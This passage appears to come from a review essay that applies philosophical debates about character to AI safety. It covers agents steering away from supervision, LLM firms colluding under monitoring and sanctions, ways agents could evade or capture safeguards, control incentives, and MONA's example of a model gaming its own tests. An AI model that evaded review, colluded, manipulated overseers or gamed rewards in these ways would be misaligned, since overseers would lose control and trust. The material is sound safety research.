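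That caution seems right, since expert skills often transfer badly. In a 1998 study by Nodine and Krupinski, radiologists searched *Where's Waldo* pictures no better than anyone else. Marchant and colleagues found in 1991 that expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a tax law that had replaced an old one. Someone expert at avoiding the temptations of one job may be no better than a beginner in the next, and possibly worse. So the skill reply removes the contradiction but gives people less reason to expect the advice to work in unfamiliar settings. Rodgers and Warmke add that some skills are hard to separate from virtue. Controlling one's anger so as not to become an abusive parent is a skill, but taking the trouble to learn it seems to require more than skill.

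Situationists could instead treat the disposition to manage one's situations as a narrow trait, perhaps prudence about invitations when calm. Merritt, Doris and Harman suggested plans that are about as narrow. One was to decide in advance not to look to other bystanders for what to do when you meet someone in distress. They warned that such plans have limits, because many of the processes that influence behaviour are hard to supervise consciously.

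In *May You Live in Interesting Times*, Snow (2013) reviews their chapter and objects that it leaves out research pointing the other way. When someone repeatedly pursues a goal in a certain kind of situation, the situation can come to trigger the goal without conscious thought. In some experiments, a temptation triggered the goal it threatened. If this is common, people can manage their situations without constant effort. That would make the disposition Kleingeld describes more realistic, but it would also make it harder to say that such dispositions are rare.

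Doris's position has also become easier to defend. Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, describes Doris's updated view as the claim that character traits have surprisingly limited influence on behaviour across diverse situations. On this view, a trait can still lead someone to turn down a dinner invitation occasionally.

The remaining reply is that institutions can manage people's situations. Merritt, Doris and Harman said that individuals can't improve without supportive company, institutions and laws. Kleingeld anticipates a version of this reply in which a moral elite arranges the social world for everyone else. She thinks situationists can't accept it, because they reject Aristotle's ideal as one that few people can reach. But ordinary people can manage an institution by making a few decisions in calm conditions and checking one another's work.

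Alfano's suggestions show that managing situations may take little character. He distinguishes people who pick among existing situations from people who produce them, as when someone chooses a healthy restaurant or cooks at home. One of his examples is an experiment by Bateson, Nettle and Roberts with an honesty box for hot drinks in a university department. People paid 2.76 times as much in weeks when a picture of eyes hung above the box as in weeks with a picture of flowers. The experiment covered only one tearoom over ten weeks, so the size of the effect may not mean much. But hanging such a picture takes no great virtue, and the person who hangs it may well underpay for coffee too.

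### When the agent does the managing

Situationist safety starts with the developer managing the AI system's situations. The developer can believe that the system has no dependable character and also that its own engineers will keep the system in safe conditions. These beliefs are about different parties, so the inconsistency Kleingeld describes doesn't arise. Her requirements apply to the developer instead, where somebody has to judge which permissions are dangerous and keep withholding them when a release is late. Engineers with a deadline are in roughly the same position as the seminary students who were running late, so a consistent situationist would want to manage the engineers' situation too, perhaps through outside audits.

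The inconsistency returns when designers leave the agent to manage part of its situation. Suppose they tell a coding agent to ask a person before it does anything irreversible. The agent now has a job much like that of Doris's guest. It has to recognise when a database command can't be undone and treat the instruction as a reason to stop, during a rushed repair as well as in a demonstration. If its designers chose to control its situation because they couldn't trust its dispositions, they are now relying on one of those dispositions.

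Designers can take back some control over an agent's situations. A payment system could hold every transfer above $1,000 for approval, regardless of the agent's judgment. But the agent may still be able to choose between sending one transfer of $1,500 and sending two of $750, which would avoid approval. Designers could prevent this with a daily limit, and in a narrow job they might close most such loopholes. In a job with many tools and few fixed steps, they will usually leave the agent some choice about when its overseers get involved.

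How much this matters depends on how far the agent shapes its situation, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. Hagop Sarkissian's *Minor Tweaks, Major Payoffs* (2010) criticises the advice to select one's situations carefully, partly for separating person and situation too sharply. Sarkissian also claims that people influence their situations as much as their situations influence them. Alfano replies that influence can run both ways without being equal, and he thinks situations have the stronger influence. Little about AI agents follows from either view, because designers can change how much an agent influences its situation. A system that only answers questions in a text box has little influence, while an agent that assigns work to other agents and writes the summaries its overseer reads has much more.

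### What steering requires

Kleingeld's argument can also be used against the critics of situationist safety. If situations govern conduct, they should also govern an agent's choices among situations. An agent might avoid review when its instructions are curt and ask for review when they are polite. It would be choosing its situations, but its choices wouldn't consistently move it toward or away from review.

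Suppose an agent can get free of supervision only by making five choices in a row that lead away from it. An agent with a settled aim that makes such a choice 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of succeeding. If a second agent's choices depend on details that vary at random, so that each is equally likely to lead toward or away from supervision, its chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

The objection assumes that an agent behaves differently when supervised and unsupervised, but also that it chooses among situations fairly consistently, since otherwise it wouldn't steer toward any particular kind. Both can be true of the same agent, but only if the disposition behind its choices is more stable than its outward conduct. A critic therefore can't argue both that AI systems have no stable dispositions and that they will steadily work their way out of human control.

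This doesn't make designed situations a reliable safeguard, because an agent can do harm without steering. In the earlier arithmetic, an agent that chose by coin toss in 30% of its situations raised the rate of misconduct about tenfold. With the earlier chance of about 3% of getting free, a system that runs a thousand times would succeed in about 31 of those runs. A narrow trait can also be enough, since an agent that avoids review only when a deadline is near will avoid it most of the time in an office where a deadline is always near.

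A stable aim matters most when designers try to correct an agent's behavior. If an agent drifts into unsupervised work because of a quirk in how people phrase its instructions, designers can change the phrasing and the drift will probably stop. The nearest unblocked strategy argument therefore requires an aim that survives each fix. A strong tendency to finish the task would be enough, and it needn't amount to character in any rich sense.

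### The politician and the cameras

Designers therefore need to know whether an agent whose conduct varies with its circumstances has a stable aim behind the variation. Kleingeld's other argument against situationism is about this problem in people. She imagines a politician who believes she ought to help people in need, but who helps them only when cameras are present. The politician is a consistent egoist who helps when it will win her votes, and the cameras matter a great deal to that. A situationist would miss this aim and conclude that she has at most a local trait of helping in front of cameras, because the cameras have no bearing on whether anyone needs help.

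Kleingeld argues that situationists consider too few explanations. When they find that people are neither consistently good nor consistently bad by ordinary moral standards, they attribute people's conduct to the situation. This leaves out traits such as egoism, cowardice and moral laziness, which produce good conduct in some circumstances and bad conduct in others.

Kleingeld applies this to Milgram's experiments. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, the share of subjects who obeyed to the end fell from 65% to about 20%. The drop suggests the power of the situation, since the shocks were no less wrong over the telephone. Fear of embarrassment could also explain it, because someone who obeys out of that fear would find it easier to defy the experimenter by telephone than in person. Kleingeld doesn't claim to know that this is what happened. To find out, researchers would have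 to follow the same people through many situations, which she notes they have almost never done.

A follow-up to the seminary experiment gives her some support. In 1978, Batson and colleagues sent students to deliver data to another building and told some of them that the researchers were counting on it. Among the hurried students, seven out of ten who thought nobody was counting on them stopped for a person slumped on the way, compared with one out of ten who thought somebody was. Snow reports that the experimenters concluded that the students were torn over whom to help, and that hurry alone did not explain their conduct. With only ten students in each group, the result is suggestive at best, but it shows how a response to circumstances can turn out to be a response to reasons.

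Kleingeld's argument works better for some experiments than for others. It is hard to think of a lasting aim that finding a dime would serve and that would also lead someone to pick up a stranger's papers. Similarly, in the tearoom, a picture of eyes doesn't make people more likely to be caught underpaying, so a clear-headed egoist would ignore it. If people pay more when it is there, they are probably responding to the picture itself.

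This suggests telling the two apart by changing a feature's appearance separately from its bearing on the suspected aim. Suppose the politician learns that a camera is switched off. If she is an egoist, she will probably stop helping, whereas someone with a habit of helping near cameras will carry on. A developer could similarly compare an AI agent's conduct in two cases. In the first, a notice says that monitoring is on, but the agent has good evidence that nobody reads the logs. In the second, there is no notice, but the agent can work out that somebody reads them. If its conduct follows the real chance of detection across many such changes, a stable aim becomes the better explanation. The test can mislead if the agent has misjudged that chance or suspects that the evidence is part of a test.

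Until somebody makes such a comparison, the two kinds of agent may have identical records, and monitoring would keep both well behaved. They behave differently when they can affect the monitoring. A politician with a habit of helping near cameras has no particular reason to care where the cameras are, but the egoist will call the press before she visits a hospital and keep reporters out of her meetings with donors.

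## The case that designed situations can still hold capable agents

The politician can keep reporters out of her meetings with donors because she decides who attends. If the law required a camera in every such meeting and a court kept the recordings, she would be just as selfish but less able to act on it. Defenders of designed situations want to place AI agents under similar constraints that the agents don't control.

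### Moving first

Designers choose what an agent can access before it starts acting. An agent without bank credentials can't spend money, however well it argues. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares such choices to setting the number of players in a game, which isn't learned through play. The paper is about the modules inside a single AI system, but the comparison also works for agents in a workplace.

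Designers have less of an advantage if agents can add participants, as when an agent with permission to start copies of itself turns one participant into fifty. Designers also tend to make changes rarely, at a release or a quarterly review, while the agent acts thousands of times in between. Chai claims only that good institutions can make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable.

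Carlsmith's distinction between options and incentives closely parallels one that Pierucci and colleagues draw from earlier work on multi-agent systems, between "regimentation", which means hard limits on what agents can do, and "enforcement", which means monitoring and sanctions. Regimentation gives the agent nothing to weigh up, but it doesn't suit every job. If an agent's job is to set prices, nobody can take away its ability to set them too high.

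### Making compliance pay

Institutional AI, the framework Pierucci and colleagues published in January 2026, relies mainly on enforcement, which is meant to make compliance the best choice even for an agent with bad goals.

The argument starts from a base game, which consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action. A problem arises when the best combination overall is not an equilibrium. For example, ten agents sharing a computer might get the most done if each ran one job at a time, but any one of them would gain by running two.

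The institution changes the game by subtracting a sanction from the payoff of any agent that departs from the prescribed action:

payoff under the institution = original payoff − sanction.

If the sanction for departing from the best combination is larger than the most any agent could gain by it, nobody gains by departing alone, and the combination becomes an equilibrium. For example, if a second job is worth $5 to the agent that runs it, a $6 fine is enough, provided it is certain to be imposed. The agents don't have to care about one another or about the rules. Pierucci and colleagues write that agents may keep any internal goals, including a preference for deception.

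A "governance graph" determines when sanctions apply. Its nodes are the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its edges are the permitted moves between them. Each edge has a trigger, a penalty and a duration. A public, machine-readable file called the manifest lists the rules. A component called the Oracle checks public records of the agents' conduct for violations, and another, the Controller, moves agents around the graph and applies the penalties. A log records every such event, and nobody can delete or rewrite its entries.

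The graph can have as few as two standings, active and suspended. This leaves designers little to calibrate, but a small pricing oddity then brings the same penalty as a cartel, and an aggressive agent may accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. Adding warnings and fines allows milder responses. The framework also includes ways back to good standing, so an agent with a bad record still has a reason to improve.

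Pierucci and colleagues think this approach scales better than checking the agents themselves. Two agents that are safe separately may behave badly together, so an inspector would have to examine pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, but the inspector has to check the rules only once. However, a thousand agents may gain more by colluding than ten can, so a fine large enough to deter ten may need checking again.

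They also claim to make compliance a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, but their derivation shows only that an agent gains nothing by being the only one that doesn't comply. Agents that stop complying together might each gain more than the fine. Competition authorities face this problem with cartels, and one of their answers is leniency for a member that reports the rest, which gives every member a reason to defect. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* includes leniency and whistleblowing among the methods designers could adapt for AI agents, although it can be hard to attribute conduct to a particular agent.

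### A worked example

Suppose that an agent can comply for a month and earn $1,000, or collude and earn $1,300 before penalties. Let p be the chance that overseers catch it colluding, and S the penalty if they do. Colluding is then worth 1,300 − pS on average, so complying pays at least as well when

pS ≥ 300.

Pierucci and colleagues use this deterrence condition in a companion paper where detection is uncertain. The chance of detection times the penalty must at least equal the gain from colluding. If the chance of detection is 0.5, a penalty of $600 is enough. With a penalty of $1,000, colluding is worth only $800.

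Suppose the agent can move its collusion to an unmonitored channel for $50 worth of effort, which cuts p to 0.1. (In crime prevention, this is called displacement.) With the $1,000 penalty, colluding is now worth 1,300 − 50 − 100 = $1,150, which beats complying. The designers could make the two options equal by raising the penalty to $2,500, but only if the agent or its owner has that much to lose. They could also penalise the hiding itself. An expected penalty of $150 would also make them equal, provided the agent can't easily hide that as well.

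Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence too. If overseers penalise a complying agent with probability f, complying is worth 1,000 − fS, and the original condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ 300. If p is 0.5 and f is 0.2, the $1,000 penalty is just large enough.

An institution can hold an agent by incentives alone only if the agent does better by complying than by ordinary misconduct or by any way it can find to interfere with the institution. The payoff argument assumes that agents can't interfere by altering the rules, the records or the enforcers, but critics of situationist safety expect a capable agent to do this.

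Designers also need to know roughly what the agent wants, even though Pierucci and colleagues describe their framework as agnostic about what goes on inside agents. A penalty sized for an agent that gains $300 by colluding won't deter one that gains $3,000, or one that has no interest in money.

### Colluding firms

The companion paper tests the framework in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Pierucci and colleagues used two products and two firms, each run by a language model instructed to maximise the firm's long-run profit. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that AI firms in this kind of setting soon divided up the market, each taking over the product it could make more cheaply, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not message each other.

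Pierucci and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first condition, firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it, listed the forbidden practices and warned that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, firms faced the full institution, in which a program looked for signs of collusion each round and issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and suspensions. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms had specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, relative to a competitive equilibrium.

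| Condition | Mean collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, they colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The institution lowered the collusion score in all six pairings.

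The institution relied on frequent punishment. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs passed without any of these. If compliance had clearly been the best choice from the start, we would expect far fewer fines. It seems more likely that firms colluded, were punished and then changed course.

Some of the improvement may also be due to how the researchers set up and measured the market. The program monitored specialisation and concentration, the same two things the collusion score measures, so firms may have learned to keep those figures down without competing much harder. The program measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares, and a firm couldn't get relief from penalties until that sum fell to 0.65 or below. Two firms can meet that standard with one still holding 77% of a product's sales. Total profits did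 fall by about 16%, which suggests more competition, although the fines probably explain part of the fall.

The firms under the institution also received more information. Each round, they received a notice with their standing and advice to diversify across products, while the notice to firms with the written ban never changed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. A fourth condition with the same notices and no penalties would be useful.

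Even so, the drop in severe collusion from 44.4% to 5.6% is good evidence that enforced rules can restrain agents much more than written ones. It is weaker evidence against the objection about capable agents, because these firms could only choose quantities and write notes to themselves. The Oracle was a simple program with set thresholds and no language model, so the firms could not persuade it. They also had no access to the log and no way to set up a third firm. Pierucci and colleagues name the small market and the gaming of thresholds as limits of their study, and want researchers to deliberately attack such institutions.

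### Limited roles

The engineer Eric Drexler would rather not create agents that control so much of their situation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a range of services that perform tasks, rather than as a mind with its own goals. He later called an organisation built on this idea an "open agency".

Suppose a company wants to build a factory. In Drexler's open agency, several models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from AI systems, and separate agents carry out parts of it, each with a schedule and a budget. Monitors report on progress, and people revise the plan. The model that drew up the winning plan has no part in building the factory, and most of the plans are discarded. A model of any capability could fill any of these roles, so the proposal doesn't depend on keeping AI systems weak.

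*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a 2026 essay, gives two reasons to expect this to be safe. A task with a fixed budget and deadline gives a system no general reason to accumulate power, since using fewer resources counts as doing better. Collusion is also difficult among systems whose jobs are to compete with, criticise and monitor one another, especially if they differ in training and can't communicate freely. On this view, the results can be trustworthy even if no single component is.

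In the same essay, Drexler concedes that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour gaining resources and might get round constraints. He answers that high capability doesn't require such goals, so developers can avoid them. He may be right, but then his proposal rests partly on the agents' dispositions. An agent that left training with an unbounded goal would still have that goal after somebody gave it a bounded task.

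Bounded tasks carry some risk too. An agent with an hour left to finish a job may find that the quickest way is to use a colleague's password, even if it has no use for the password afterwards. Handovers between roles also take time, so a manager in a hurry may let the planner carry out its own plan. Drexler thinks merging the roles would gain little on large projects, which need separate planning, reporting and auditing anyway. This seems less true of the many smaller jobs companies give to agents.

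Dividing power also means that some AI systems have power over others. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru placed language-model agents in formal government roles under different authority structures and scored how often they broke rules or abused their positions. They conclude that developers should have to establish the integrity of such agents before deploying them, rather than assume it afterwards. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, but lists an unsolved gap in that agents with human-level general ability will need mechanisms beyond those designed for weaker ones.

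### Layers around a market

Some developers may build a division of labour without planning to. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a network of narrower agents that delegate work to one another. No developer could test such a network before release, because no one would release it as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose governing the market where the agents deal with each other, using four layers of protection: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

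Several of the proposed measures would create conditions that the payoff argument assumes. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, so that it has something to lose. It would also need a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, so that the owner could not escape a penalty by deleting the agent and starting another copy. Other measures are closer to regimentation. For example, an agent in the part of the market that runs code could call an agent in the part that holds data only through a monitored gateway.

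They expect each measure to fail sometimes, and rely on the measures failing for different reasons. Suppose a harmful act has to get past four checks, each of which misses it one time in ten. If the misses are independent, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. But if there is also a 1% chance that the agents have gained control of the computers that run all four checks, about one attempt in 100 succeeds, and a fifth check on the same computers would hardly help.

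Tomašev and colleagues raise this danger themselves. Their scheme needs some central infrastructure, and they warn that powerful people or the emerging AGI could capture it and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They doubt that human approval will be enough, since a highly capable system might manipulate the people who give it or send them more requests than they can check. They also describe a "leakage problem," in which the channels that make the market valuable by letting it affect the outside world are all possible ways out.

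Pierucci and colleagues make the whole manifest public so that agents can see that complying benefits them and outsiders can audit the rules. Tomašev and colleagues disagree on this point because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any threshold the agents know about. They would hide the monitoring systems and the conditions that trigger an intervention. Designers could combine the two approaches by publishing what they forbid and what the penalty is while keeping their detection methods secret, roughly as tax authorities do. This works only until agents infer the methods from who gets caught, which may not take long if thousands of them can share what they observe.

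### Institutions that agents help to make

Törnberg, who proposed comparing matched groups of agents under different rules, drew up seven principles for designing agents' institutions. He took the principles from research on human institutions and illustrated them with scientific publishing. For most of them, he notes how the arrangement could go wrong.

| Principle | Example in a journal for AI agents | What could go wrong |
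|---|---|---|
| Contribute in return for benefits | Operators earn the right to submit by reviewing | Superficial reviews and collusion |
| Keep authority accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Established reviewers accumulate power |
| Separate different functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and others judge its importance | The parts may stop working together |
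| Preserve independent judgment | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | Agents that seem independent share the same errors |
| Reward criticism and correction | Replications earn credit | Agents raise strategic or pointless challenges |
| Let people set the direction | People choose research goals and agents choose methods | Agents pursue only what is easy to measure |
| Learn and adapt | Researchers compare sets of rules and revise them | Rules that work alone fail in combination |

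Many entries in the last column describe agents changing the institution from inside. Törnberg expects this, writing that institutions also emerge through interaction and that official structures can diverge from what people do. For instance, the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident developed conventions and a division of labour that no designer had written. Törnberg also warns that authority can be captured, including through the mechanisms meant to keep it accountable. If reviewing well earns an agent the power to judge other reviewers, a group of agents could rate one another highly until they control the journal.

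Human institutions rely heavily on reputation, which works because a person can't easily become someone else. It works less well for agents, because operators can copy them, replace them or run them under changing identities, so Törnberg would hold the operators responsible. That gives operators a reason to supervise their agents, but it does little to restrain an agent that disregards the consequences for its operator.

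Törnberg treats all seven principles as hypotheses, and researchers have begun to build environments for testing them. *House Rules* introduces a small economy in which AI agents play poker, trade code and talk in a public chat, while experimenters vary how the agents are scored and whether they can review trades. Experiments like this could measure how quickly agents weaken a rule. We would learn more about the objection from that than from another test of whether agents obey the rule.

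### What an agent can and cannot change

Each of these proposals depends on some features of the situation staying as the designers left them. These features can be judged by what someone would have to do to change them. A feature is hard to change if that means installing hardware, forging a cryptographic signature or altering records that another organisation holds, and much easier to change if someone only has to agree.

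The logs that Tomašev and colleagues propose are a good example of a hard feature. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so if an old entry is changed, every later code stops matching. Anyone with a copy of the latest code can detect the change, and an agent can't prevent this by being more persuasive. But the codes only show whether entries were altered after they were recorded, not whether they were true or what the agent did elsewhere.

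Trust is easy to change, as with the reviewer who reads faster after approving hundreds of good pieces of work. An agent's reputation and a team's informal habits are also easy to change, because the agent's everyday actions affect them.

Permissions are easier to misjudge because they seem fixed when a computer enforces them exactly. But an administrator can usually change one in a few seconds, so a permission is about as secure as the administrator's willingness to say no. An agent that keeps asking for wider access, with a good reason each time, has a fair chance of getting it. So does an agent that never asks but is slow and expensive to use without that access.

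Features of a situation that are hard for an agent to change often depend on features that are easy to change. An agent may be unable to forge a manager's signature on a payment but easily get the manager to sign. A computer with no network connection stays isolated until an engineer plugs in a cable to fix something else. Designers who call a safeguard unbreakable should therefore check who can switch it off and how much contact the agent has with those people.

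Designers can't make everything hard to change, because they need to correct their own mistakes. The graph in Pierucci and colleagues' framework is fixed, so no agent can talk anybody into loosening it, but any loophole also stays open. Törnberg's seventh principle calls for revising the rules, which would close loopholes but also give the agents somebody to persuade. Designers could ease this conflict by making rules harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, any overseer could withdraw a permission at once, but granting a new one would require two people who don't work with the agent and a two-week wait.

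## The case for shaping what an agent wants to do to its situation

On the third view of the problem, an agent's ability to change its situation is dangerous mainly when the agent has a reason to change it for the worse, so developers should work on that reason. An agent may be able to talk its overseers into wider access but never try, because it would gain nothing by it. A two-week wait before granting a permission matters only if somebody might press for a permission they shouldn't have.

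Everitt (2018) argues that people can choose a system's goals because they design it, and that its intelligence is no threat as long as it only strives to help people achieve their own goals. If a system much more intelligent than people is trying to escape, they may find it nearly impossible to control. Everitt expects it to be hard to give a system the right goals, partly because human values are so specific. Most of the technical proposals aim for less than a full set of good goals. They try to design an agent with no reason to influence particular things, such as a reviewer's opinion or the camera that monitors it. In the earlier arithmetic, this would lower q, the chance that the agent picks an unsupervised situation, without reducing its share of control.

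### Testing an objective for a control incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work out when an objective gives an agent such a reason. They represent the agent's problem as a causal influence diagram. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (whatever it maximises), and the rest for other facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The results cover diagrams with a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole strategy.

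An agent has a control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X, taken separately from everything else its decision affects, makes a difference to its expected utility. To check this, start from an optimal strategy and imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision stays the same. There is a control incentive on X if, given what the agent has observed and whichever optimal strategy we start from,

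expected utility with X as it would be under d ≠ expected utility.

If the diagram is right, it is often enough on its own to rule out a control incentive on X. Such an incentive requires a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Without a path from the decision to X, the agent can't change X, and without a path from X to the utility, it gains nothing by changing X. Everitt and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any diagram with the full path, some way of filling in the numbers gives the agent the incentive, so a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

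Their main example is a recommender that picks posts for a user in order to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on, so the recommender has a control incentive on those opinions. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect clicks, but the recommender has no control incentive on them because it can't change them.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) illustrates this with a numerical example. A recommender chooses a sequence of five posts, each linked below the one before, and the user leaves the site at the first link they don't click. The user clicks on a cat link half the time. They click on the first panda link only 40% of the time, but reading that post makes them fond enough of pandas to click on every later panda link. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴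 + 0.5⁵ clicks, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks will show pandas.

Suppose we keep the panda posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after cat posts, which we assume don't affect their view of pandas. Each panda link then has a 40% chance of being clicked, and the expected number of clicks falls from 2 to about 0.66. Because the expected number changes, the recommender has a control incentive on the user's opinions by definition.

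Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the objective so that the recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinions. The recommender would maximise the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, instead of real clicks. Developers could train that model on how people respond to each post when they see it on its own. Changes in the user's opinions would then no longer affect what the recommender maximises.

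| Posts shown | Real clicks expected | Clicks predicted from original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The redesigned recommender chooses cats. It still tries to show people things they like, because predicted clicks still count toward its objective. But it gets about half as many real clicks, so a company that depends on advertising would need some other reason to adopt it.

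The same analysis applies to overseers. If an agent maximises a reviewer's approval, its actions affect its utility through the reviewer's opinion, so misleading the reviewer is one way to score well.

### Path-specific objectives

The recommender's redesign is one case of a general method that *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops for "delicate" parts of the world. A variable is delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and somebody could easily harm it by influencing it on purpose. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its recommender should encourage, and leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't help if changing them brings more clicks.

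Designers first choose a default action and estimate what would happen to the delicate variables under it. They then score every action the agent considers as if the delicate variables had followed that default course:

score of action a = expected reward from a, with the delicate variables as they would be under the default action.

The agent gets no credit for changing the delicate variables, but it can still respond to them as it finds them. Effects that reach the reward by other routes count as usual.

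Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Designers score the path-specific agent's plans as if the person were still on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing the person and taking the short way scores nothing, and the agent goes the long way round. The researchers also tried a version of this agent that acts at random 10% of the time. It has no reason to push the person in, but when it does so by accident, it takes the short way, which is now clear, without stopping to help.

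The loss of the 9 points is intended, but the approach has other drawbacks. Designers can't in general measure path-specific effects over several steps by experiment, so they have to compute them in a simulation or make further assumptions. They also have to observe the delicate variables, which is difficult when those variables are beliefs. Somebody has to decide which variables are delicate, and that is partly a moral question.

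The method also requires delicate variables to be "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives any amount of careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are already influenced in many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. An overseer's attention seems less stable, since routine alone can make it fade.

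### When a system changes its own inputs

A recommender that gets its users keen on pandas also changes the data it will learn from next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash-prediction system that learns from summer driving and is then used in snow also has its inputs shift, but it didn't cause the shift.

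A system that changes its inputs may be doing its job. If a collision alarm works, drivers brake in time and its predictions of crashes turn out false. But a news recommender can change its inputs by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which makes its predictions more accurate. Krueger and colleagues consider that cheating, because the designers wanted better predictions about the readers they had.

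They distinguish between present and revealed incentives, which the path criterion doesn't. An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is "revealed" to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is "hidden". Developers often unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, and a harmless-looking change to the training method can reveal it even if the objective stays the same.

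To test this, they had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. The training method counted only the current round, so the agent should have learned to defect. If it cooperated, it had learned to give up reward now to improve its future situation, which the designers were trying to prevent.

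Simple learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier were in better positions at selection time, so their habits spread. Agents trained with another method, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without selection, by cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just when its previous cooperation is paying off, so it gives the current move too much credit for the payoff.

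Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, another gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the game, though with ten learners and selection at every step the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, it caused extra drift in interests only above 60% accuracy, perhaps because weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

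Two years later, Farquhar and colleagues used path-specific objectives in the same simulation to remove the recommender's incentive to change readers' interests. Those interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained because recommendations can change readers even without that incentive. A recommender that chose articles at random still changed its readers somewhat, and an accurate one shows people the same topics again and again.

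These simulations are small and old, but personalised chatbots now raise the same worry in a less predictable form. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts its users' preferences toward what is commercially or politically valuable and then serves them. A path-specific objective for a chatbot would require an estimate of how each user's beliefs would have developed by default. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) suggests how hard that would be. In a study of chatbots that steer users toward hidden incentives, the researchers measured changes in people's beliefs over 1,035 conversations with language models. Leading models' predictions of these changes correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted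 for at most about a quarter of the variation.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive many steps afterwards, so an agent can learn to arrange its situation early to get more reward later. Myopic optimisation credits each action only for its immediate reward. An agent trained this way may be useless at long tasks, because it doesn't learn to prepare for later steps.

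Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add the foresight back through an overseer:

ordinary objective = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA objective = reward now + the overseer's approval.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval is the overseer's forecast, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. By the path criterion, an ordinary agent has control incentives on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has them only on the immediate result of its action and on the reward and approval for that step. Training therefore gives a MONA agent no reason to set up a trick that would earn reward in later steps, even if it can already see how.

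The researchers compared the two methods in three small environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts lists, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. It generally earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests, although both methods used the same feedback.

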